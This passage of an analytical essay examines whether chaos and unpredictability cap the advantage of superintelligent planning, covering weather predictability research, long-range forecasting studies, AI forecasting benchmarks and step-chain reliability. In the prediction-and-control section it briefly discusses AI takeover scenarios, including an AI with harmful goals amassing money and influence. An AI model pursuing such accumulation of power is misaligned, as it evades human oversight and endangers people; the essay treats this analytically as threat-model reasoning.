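where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate λ belongs to the system, while δ depends on how well somebody has measured it. In a period of length 1/λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov time, errors grow about 2.7-fold.

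Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the starting error is 1% of the tolerable one, Δ/δ is 100 and the forecast lasts about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement multiplies Δ/δ by 10 but adds only about 6.6 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerable one. Forecast range therefore grows with the logarithm of precision, much as search depth in chess grows with the logarithm of computation.

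*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, the curved edge sends it away at a slightly wrong angle, and the error widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by about five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

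By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who starts with an error of a hundredth of a millimetre can predict about five bounces. Reducing the error 100,000-fold, to the width of an atom, adds about seven more. Quantum mechanics then prevents further progress, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this reasoning to an AI with unlimited computing power. The AI would still have instruments of finite precision and theories not tested under all conditions, and it would still face outside disturbances, heat and quantum noise. It could reduce some of these errors but not all, so the paper concludes that any system we can prove to be chaotic offers diminishing returns to intelligence.

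An intelligent forecaster could still predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system, even when particular events are unpredictable. For example, we can predict that July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next July. In more complicated systems, the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Even then, some patterns may survive, and a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

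AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games to show where extra intelligence helps. A superintelligence can't beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses because the game is too easy. Nobody, including a superintelligence, can plan a dozen bounces ahead in pinball. In chess, which is hard but predictable, machines are far better than people. Chaos would support the human-ceiling claim only if long-term strategy were like pinball and human strategists were already close to the limit.

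### When better measurement stops helping

In the formula, more precision always extends the forecast, but the precision required grows rapidly with the length of the forecast. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a model of the atmosphere in which forecasts cannot extend past a fixed limit, however small the starting error.

Small weather patterns change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take a day to spread from patterns 100 kilometres across to patterns 200 kilometres across, half a day from 50 to 100 kilometres, a quarter of a day from 25 to 50, and so on. If the only errors are in 100-kilometre patterns, the 200-kilometre patterns stay predictable for a day. If we measure the 100-kilometre patterns accurately too, so that the only errors are in 50-kilometre patterns, we can predict for a day and a half.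 If the only errors are in 25-kilometre patterns, we can predict for a day and three-quarters. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so the total never reaches two days.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. Lorenz's 1963 model has only ordinary chaos, because it lacks interacting large and small scales.

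With ordinary chaos, an AI that measures and models the world better than people do can always forecast further ahead than they can, if only a little. Better measurement and modeling eventually stop extending its forecasts if the system has the real butterfly effect.

### What weather forecasting shows

Weather is the best test of the chaos argument, because forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn how accurate they were. By a common rule of thumb, forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade. If errors double every two days, forecasting a day further ahead requires cutting the initial error by about 30%. Heninger and Johnson note that the improvement looks linear, and guess that forecasters have been using exponentially more computation on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

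The usual estimate of the limit on weather forecasting is about two weeks. It goes back to Charney and colleagues in 1966, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later models gave similar or slightly higher figures. According to a 2019 estimate, making today's starting errors ten times smaller would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, the limit was 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

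*Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024) has since challenged this limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions that would have led the model to the weather that actually followed. They ran a forecast, compared it with the real weather, calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. This reduced the ten-day forecast error for the Pacific Northwest by more than 90%.

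Vonich and Hakim then applied the method to 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). The adjustments cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. On average, the adjustments were about as large as the errors weather centres typically make in estimating the state of the atmosphere. In a subset of 61 cases, the adjusted forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

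The longest forecasts needed extremely fine adjustments. Hakim (2025) reported in a talk that calculations failed at about 14 days with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. With 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen, the method worked for about 32 days, at which point the computer's memory also ran out.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim wanted to show that suitable starting conditions exist, and left open whether anyone can find them in advance. They argued that if a forecast can follow the real atmosphere for a month, the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least that long.

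Another possible explanation is that the adjustments compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the gap.

Their later work makes this explanation more plausible. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this restriction, the error reduction from changing the starting conditions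 alone fell to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. They now say that possible overfitting makes it less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues gave machine-learning weather models slightly different starting conditions and found that the models also seem to lack the real butterfly effect. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that uses one-day steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps includes faster processes, and small errors grow much more quickly in it. Its forecasts are useful for only 2 days, although it also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. So a model may forecast better because it leaves out details that a more realistic one would have to get right.

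These results make the two-week limit less certain without showing that forecasters can forecast accurately beyond it. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine machine-learning models did well for up to about 15 days, but often became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons when run for a year.

Still, the history of weather forecasting shows why an estimated limit should not be treated as a law. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The old estimate was for how long it would take to find past weather that closely matched today's, and the new models use data quite differently.

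Weather prediction has a limit even if that limit is 30 days rather than two weeks. Knowing the exact figure helps little in judging whether an AI could foresee the next decade of politics. That depends on whether societies have a similar limit and, if so, how far ahead it lies.

### Whether societies behave like the weather

The fourth step of the argument has the least evidence. Nobody has equations for a national economy that would let us calculate λ, so we can't use the formula to work out whether the limit is a month or a century. AI Impacts thinks that markets probably involve some chaos but are better described as "anti-inductive", meaning that traders look for patterns and make them disappear by acting on them. This makes prices hard to predict for a reason other than chaos. Whoever spots a pattern first can still profit from it, so intelligence may be worth a lot even if the pattern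 doesn't last.

A system can also be predictable even when its parts are chaotic. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of chaotic activity in neurons at less than a second, but people routinely predict that a colleague will come to work tomorrow.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if unpredictability ruled out superintelligent planning, it would also rule out human planning, yet people make plans that work. A defender of the unpredictability argument therefore has to say that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science will keep progressing.

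Vanessa Kosoy raised a more technical objection in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that the relevant results in chaos theory concern bounded systems, whose states stay within fixed limits, as temperatures and winds do. In many such systems, the probabilities settle into the same long-run pattern whatever the starting point, so all information about the start is lost. But wealth and technology have no upper limit on the timescales that matter here, and both have kept growing rather than settling. Kosoy accepted that physical limits will eventually stop this growth, but she thought humanity was so far from them that an AI had ample room to plan better than people.

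Growth can preserve the effects of early decisions that would fade in a bounded system. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 6%, the second will be a third larger after thirty years. But this doesn't make either firm's future easy to predict, because compounding also enlarges forecasting errors. Someone who expects the first firm to grow by 6% a year will overestimate its size after thirty years by a third.

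Barak replied that one can separate the future into a predictable component and a chaotic one. The predictable component keeps changing, as a growing economy does, but a relatively simple baseline describes it best. The chaotic component is just noise over the long run. Since complex rules are more sensitive to noise, he expected the predictable component to account for most of the accuracy that anyone could achieve.

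Barak accepted that parts of the distant future are predictable, but doubted that predicting them takes unusual intelligence. Records of political and business forecasts can test this, but they can't settle the whole question, because a planner also needs to know what would happen if she acted differently. A finance minister may be confident that the economy will grow by about 2% a year and still have no idea which of ten reforms would raise that to 2.5%.

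Kosoy's answer was to plan from the slow processes back to the fast ones. She argued that this works because a fast process tends to settle into an equilibrium, which then influences slower processes. For example, a railway company deciding where to build over the next forty years needs to predict average ticket sales, because its annual income, and therefore how much it can build, depends on them. It doesn't need to predict individual journeys, which hardly affect that income. Barak's next reply addressed her other criticisms but not this one.

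Some weather forecasters now do something similar. The period from two weeks to two months ahead is known as a "predictability desert". In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built a model for this period that predicts only slowly varying features and ignores unpredictable details. It did about as well as the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF, and better on several measures at five to six weeks. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) also reports skill comparable to ECMWF's, using a model that learned slow climate processes from 10,000 years of simulated weather. Finding the predictable part took sophisticated methods, which counts against the view that distant forecasts need only simple rules.

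Kosoy's approach depends on the averages staying stable. If a new technology or a war changes how people travel, the railway company's estimate of ticket sales will be wrong for decades, however well it understood the old pattern. Heninger and Johnson's warning about statistics that change unpredictably applies here. Long-term planning is harder where a single fast event can permanently change the average than where such events average out.

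Another reader pointed out to Barak and Edelman that we can predict some things extremely far ahead, such as that the Sun has billions of years left, so a prediction horizon in years means little until we know how fast errors grow. AI Impacts guesses that the slow churning of rock inside the Earth has a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years, so even if it is chaotic, the chaos hardly limits predictions for the next century. But knowing the Sun's lifetime gives an AI no advantage over people, because they know it too. An AI would need facts about the future that are predictable but difficult to work out.

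AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion about the whole essay. It accepts that extra intelligence helps less when a system is chaotic, but sees no proof that the remaining advantage is close to zero, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

### Prediction and control

Chaos is a serious problem for plans that must work without correction. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes the tone of voice a person uses with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. It calls such a plan ridiculous because several steps would depend on things no intelligence could predict.

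Most successful planners don't work like this. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores many points, and catch it again when it returns. They can't predict the ball twelve bounces ahead any better than a beginner can, but they rarely need to because they avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

Sometimes one can also control the chaotic motion itself. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* mentions the double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which swings unpredictably but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a more general method that uses small, well-timed nudges.

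In a simple model of an insect population, x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and next year's fraction is r × x × (1 − x), where r measures how fast the insects breed. When r is 3.9, the population is chaotic. If two populations start a thousandth apart, their sizes will typically bear little relation to each other after about fifteen years.

The population would stay the same from year to year at one level, about 0.744. This level is unstable, because any deviation from it nearly doubles each year and changes direction. But the population sometimes comes close to it, and a keeper who wants to hold the population there can wait until it does. If the population is then 0.001 too high, the model predicts that it will be 0.0019 too low next year. The keeper can prevent this by raising r from 3.90 to 3.91 for a year, perhaps by providing slightly more food.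 If she counts the population and makes a small correction every year, she can hold it steady for as long as she likes without ever looking more than a year ahead.

The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict also makes them responsive to small nudges. To steer the insect population, the keeper needs to count the insects often enough, know which way a nudge will push them, and act before the deviation grows. If her counts arrive five years late, any errors in them will have grown about 25-fold.

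Governments and companies only partly meet these conditions. A central bank can measure inflation every month and adjust interest rates, but the effects take a year or more to appear, and economists disagree about their size. City planners can keep traffic flowing smoothly by adjusting signals, but a government that has started a war can't undo it a month later. Unlike insects in a mathematical model, people also react to being steered, and a rival may push the system in the opposite direction.

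Where control is possible, an AI might have an advantage that doesn't depend on foresight, because it could watch more indicators and respond faster. AI Impacts similarly expects a pinball-playing AI to win through quicker reactions or by steering the ball away from chaotic areas. However, frequent correction divides a long task into many short ones, each with results that somebody can check. Barak and Edelman expect AI tools to be good at this kind of work, so a human chief executive could use them to steer too.

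An agent that can neither predict nor control something can still choose a plan that depends on it as little as possible. A reader who replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on LessWrong said that a superintelligent adviser would suggest such plans. Suppose a firm can build a factory that earns 10 million dollars if oil prices rise and loses 8 million if they fall, or one that earns 4 million either way. If nobody can predict oil prices and both outcomes are equally likely, the first factory earns only 1 million on average, so the firm can choose the second without a forecast. A more intelligent planner might be better at inventing options like the second factory.

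One reader told Barak and Edelman that an AI with harmful long-term goals might respond to an unpredictable world by accumulating money and influence instead of following a detailed plan for taking over. One of them replied that the measures that restrain ambitious people, such as coordination among their opponents and the threat of retaliation, might also restrain such an AI, as long as it wasn't significantly more capable than its human-led opponents.

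## Forecasting accuracy as the horizon lengthens

Everyone in this debate accepts that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. The horizon claim also requires that better forecasters lose their lead over worse ones as this happens. If a brilliant analyst and an average one are equally wrong about the world in ten years, a planner gains nothing by consulting the brilliant one, but her advice is still useful if she does badly and the average analyst does clearly worse.

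A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay predicted that the benefit of a little more intelligence would peak at intermediate horizons. To find the peak, researchers have to score the same people at several horizons.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability that somebody gave to an event and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores

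- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens
- (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The base rate, which is how often such events occur, is a harder baseline to beat. If they occur 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% will average 0.16. Two people who know nothing beyond the base rate will both average 0.16, however much they differ in intelligence.

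### Experts and superforecasters

From the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, mostly about events one to five years away. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, or to beat the base rate when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Everyone's accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. The study had almost no data on horizons beyond five years, although people often cite it as proof that long-range forecasting is futile. It also compared highly educated people with one another, so it is better evidence about the value of specialist knowledge than about the value of intelligence.

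The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, measured forecasters' cognitive ability. Mellers and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 forecasters and 199 events over two years. People who scored higher on reasoning tests forecast better, but the correlation was around 0.2, so the scores explained about 4% of the variance in accuracy. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better. Nearly all the participants were above average in ability, which probably made the correlation smaller than it would be among the general public.

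Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its participants "superforecasters". Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that ordinary participants scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70% of the population, and superforecasters higher than about 80%. This difference is small, so most of the superforecasters' lead in accuracy must have come from something else.

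Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This comparison measures the superforecasters' lead in days rather than in accuracy, and a small lead in accuracy can equal a long one in days. If accuracy fell by one point every 40 days, for example, a lead of six points would equal 240 days. The comparison shows that superforecasters were still ahead at 300 days, but not whether their lead had grown or shrunk by then. Also, 300 days is short compared with the ten years that Barak and Edelman consider.

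### Forecasts reaching 25 years

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) has since provided some evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also did this for 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

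Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted them as experts on a subject if they had worked or published on it, which gave him 15 nuclear experts and 9 border experts. These are the average Brier scores:

| Subject | Years ahead | Always giving the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
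| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecasts used the true frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance, but the nuclear experts still beat them at 10 and 25 years.

On nuclear status, the experts' lead over non-experts in Brier score grew from 0.01 at five years to 0.03 at 10 and 25 years. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because Brier scores leave little room for differences when almost none of the outcomes asked about occur. Only one of the 42 nuclear outcomes had occurred after five years, compared with five after 25.

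We can reduce this problem by comparing the average probability people gave to events that happened with the average they gave to events that didn't. At 5, 10 and 25 years, the first average was higher by 55, 58 and 63 percentage points for experts, and by 33, 38 and 39 points for non-experts. The experts' lead on this measure was 22, 20 and 24 points, and it showed no sign of shrinking as the horizon lengthened.

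On questions about borders, experts and non-experts scored the same at every horizon, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as on questions about nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that bomb engineering rests on firmer principles than the politics of secession. Both subjects had the same horizons, so how long an advantage lasts depends heavily on what people are forecasting.

Expertise differs from intelligence, but it does reflect how much relevant information someone has absorbed. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' nuclear forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could dissuade it. Barak and Edelman would expect such a simple rule to work well for long-range forecasts. But the well-educated non-experts apparently didn't know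 it, so even a simple rule can give an advantage to people who find it.

One result does support Barak and Edelman's view that sophistication matters less at longer horizons. Tetlock and colleagues combined individual forecasts by plain averaging and by a statistical method designed to make better use of information that only some forecasters have. The statistical method did best at 5 and 10 years, and plain averaging did slightly better at 25. Their explanation is that disagreement at the shorter horizons still reflected differences in specialised knowledge, whereas at 25 years it was mostly noise, which averaging removes.

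Reasoning errors can also grow with the horizon. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance over T years is 1 − 0.99^T, or about 63% over a century. Mistaking the yearly risk for the total therefore causes little error over the next year but a large one over a century. Most participants who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years raised it too little for the later periods. An agent that calculates the total correctly has an advantage that grows with the horizon, but anyone with a calculator can do the same.

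The evidence is thin. Across the three horizons, the nuclear forecasts contain ten events that came true, all involving India, Pakistan or North Korea, and Pakistan's 1998 tests are counted as five of the ten. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to choose either 0% or 10% for unlikely events, so 65% of their answers were zero. The study is enough to refute the view that every advantage disappears within a few years, but not to estimate how common lasting advantages are.

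### Questions of middling difficulty

Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to work on questions of moderate difficulty, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone", because effort is most likely to help there. Pakistan was obviously more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb, so studying that comparison would add little. Study would also have added little to a 1997 forecast of who would be president of the United States in 2022, because nobody could have worked that out.

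Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty resembles the claim that intelligence helps most at an intermediate horizon, but a question's difficulty is not the same as its horizon. In 1997, it was moderately hard to predict whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb within 25 years, while predicting whether a share price will rise tomorrow is nearly impossible. A strategist who follows Tetlock's advice might therefore skip many questions about next week and spend months on one about 2050.

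Tetlock and colleagues followed the same advice in the long-range study. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. They accept the criticism that this choice biased the results. A random sample of the things a government or company would like to know about the next 25 years might show a much smaller gap, but nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

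### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems have now caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions. The main record of their progress is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, it uses market questions, which come from prediction markets where people bet on events, and dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic and conflict databases. The systems can't have memorised the answers, because the answers don't exist yet when they make their forecasts.

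In October 2025 superforecasters still outperformed the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The next month, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. By July 2026 several systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

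Much of this success comes from reading more than people can. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. The company's system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic for one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. This advantage is probably greatest when the answer depends on facts already published, as it often does for events a few weeks away.

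*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested language models on live events, lists forecasts made close to an event's resolution among the weaknesses developers still had to fix, so AI forecasts aren't necessarily most accurate right before an event.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns long horizons. The resolved questions on ForecastBench skew towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly points out, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* also objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. So by December 2026, no superforecaster's answer in that comparison can have been checked at a horizon of more than three years. The headline scores also combine questions at different horizons, so they can't show whether the gap between strong and weak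 forecasters narrows as the horizon lengthens.

Market questions have a further problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 and found none that clearly beat the price. The superforecasters and one AI system came closest. If the best forecasters only match a price that anyone could copy, their scores on these questions are weak evidence of who would forecast better without one, and strategists planning for 2040 will usually have to forecast without one.

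Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow from a particular action or event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts interviewed for it thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. Weak conditional forecasting makes it harder to predict the effects of decisions at any horizon, so it could limit an AI chief executive even if its ordinary forecasts were excellent.

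### Thirty ventures and their results

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people and AI models on a task closer to business strategy. Both had to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. People and models received the same 500-word summaries, with names removed, and made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still open.

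Each of 19 language models compared all 30 projects in pairs. Each model saw all 435 pairs in both orders, making 870 comparisons, which the researchers turned into a ranking by counting wins. They spread the same 870 comparisons across 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and combined the managers' answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using AI or the internet.

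The researchers then compared each ranking with the amounts raised, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers.

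With only 30 projects, the lead over the best investor falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), but the lead over the managers is much clearer (p = 0.001). In a repeat with 26 other projects and no human participants, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best.

The size of the models' advantage also depends on the measure. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big successes. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, close to the 89% for some of the better models. The best investor's top five raised only 50%. The managers had apparently ranked mediocre projects in the wrong order, which lowered their correlation but would have cost them little money.

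Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, tended to forecast better, while scores for general knowledge and programming were poor predictors of forecasting accuracy. But the relationship was loose. The smallest of three Gemma models forecast better than the largest, and Claude models ranked near the bottom despite doing well on most other tests.

All the campaigns were due to close within weeks, so the tournament is evidence of an AI advantage at a short horizon. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that the quick results and standardised summaries may have favoured AI, and they call for tests over longer periods. We could test the horizon claim by following the same ventures to a later outcome.

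In pre-registered experiments, Kleinert and colleagues asked language models to evaluate 171 past venture pitches as investments and to predict whether the ventures would survive. They then compared the answers with the real outcomes and with human investors' evaluations. The models' evaluations matched fundraising results well. Their survival predictions also looked accurate, but largely because their training data contained traces of some of the firms.

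This is consistent with the view that AI's advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, but doesn't establish it. If a model has already seen what happened to a firm, nobody can tell how well it would have predicted the outcome without that knowledge. Raising money and surviving also differ in more than timing. Whether a pitch raises money depends on how readers react to it, and language models have learned from a lot of text about people's reactions. A firm's survival depends on customers, competitors and managers' later decisions, much of which isn't in any pitch.

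*VCBench* (2025) also deals with outcomes that take years to appear. It tests how well models can predict which company founders will succeed, using 9,000 anonymised profiles. By its definition of success, about 1.9% of start-ups in the wider market succeed, compared with 3.2% of those backed by the start-up programme Y Combinator and 5.6% of those backed by leading venture capital firms. The leading firms therefore pick winners 2.9 times as often as the market, although more than 94% of their picks do not succeed. Their advantage is only 3.7 percentage points, but it may be worth a lot of money because one success can pay for dozens of failures. Some of it may not be foresight, since these firms see the most promising founders first and help the companies they fund.

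### Few questions and slow answers

Forecasts from decades ago can add data quickly because their outcomes are already known, but many are too vague to score or depend on figures that nobody kept collecting, as Open Philanthropy explains in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. One of its examples is precise enough to score: a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Official statistics make this easy to check, but population also changes slowly, so a simple trend would have done well too. Skill may often matter least on the questions that are easiest to score after twenty years.

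Even a clear forecasting question can be scored against only one outcome. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. The experts scored better because no such attack happened, but the non-experts would have scored better if one had. Nobody can tell from one decade without an attack which estimate was closer to the true risk.

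AI's long-range forecasts are also hard to test because a ten-year test of today's systems will end in 2036, when they will be long obsolete. Researchers can instead ask a model about events that have already happened, but it may have learned the answers in training or find them through a search. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests. A model trained only on text from before 2000 could be tested fairly on the following 25 years, but it would probably be weaker than today's models because it would have less text to learn from.

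People also choose the questions in forecasting tournaments, and they tend to ask about things they already consider important and can define in advance. A better strategist might gain most by noticing something predictable that nobody had thought to ask about, such as a coming shortage of a material that no one tracks. Tournaments can't measure that ability because every entrant answers the same questions.

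## Why small gains in reliability can lengthen tasks greatly

Pursuing a distant goal requires carrying out a plan as well as forecasting, and a small advantage in reliability can become more valuable as the plan gets longer. This is the strongest argument against the horizon claim.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and an agent completes each step with probability p, whatever happened before. It completes n steps in a row with probability p^n. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

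n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

An agent that gets 90% of steps right can complete a chain of about 7 steps half the time. At 99%, it can complete 69 steps half the time, and at 99.9%, 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and might look like stalled progress on a test of single steps, yet it makes the chain ten times as long. When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, the chain's length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

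We can test the horizon claim in this setting by comparing two agents on chains of different lengths.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 | 2.5 |
| 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% | 69.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 36.8 | 8,500 |

The gap between the two agents' success rates, in percentage points, is widest at about 255 steps. It then narrows because both agents nearly always fail on very long chains. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay predicted this pattern, in which extra ability helps most at an intermediate horizon. But the ratio of the better agent's success rate to the other's grows without limit as the chain gets longer.

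The formula leaves out how much intelligence it takes to reduce errors. If cutting the error rate tenfold takes ten times as much computation, the length of the chain grows in proportion to computation. If it takes a hundred times as much, the length grows only with the square root of computation, so returns diminish. We therefore need evidence on how quickly errors fall as models improve.

### Execution without planning

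In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models carry out a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. They supplied the plan by naming a word on each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

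Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. With at most four sizes in each family, they did not try to fit a law to the trend.

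They also checked whether combining several answers from one model could replace a larger model, but this did not reproduce the benefit of size. At least on this task, the result lends some support to the reader who told Barak and Edelman that a bigger model is worth more than extra copies of a small one.

Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so the models must have become less accurate as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers given to each model, varying how many were wrong. The models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it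 has been going.

Making models larger did not stop earlier mistakes from leading to more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns contained no mistakes, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly, but removing the earlier turns from view reduced the problem.

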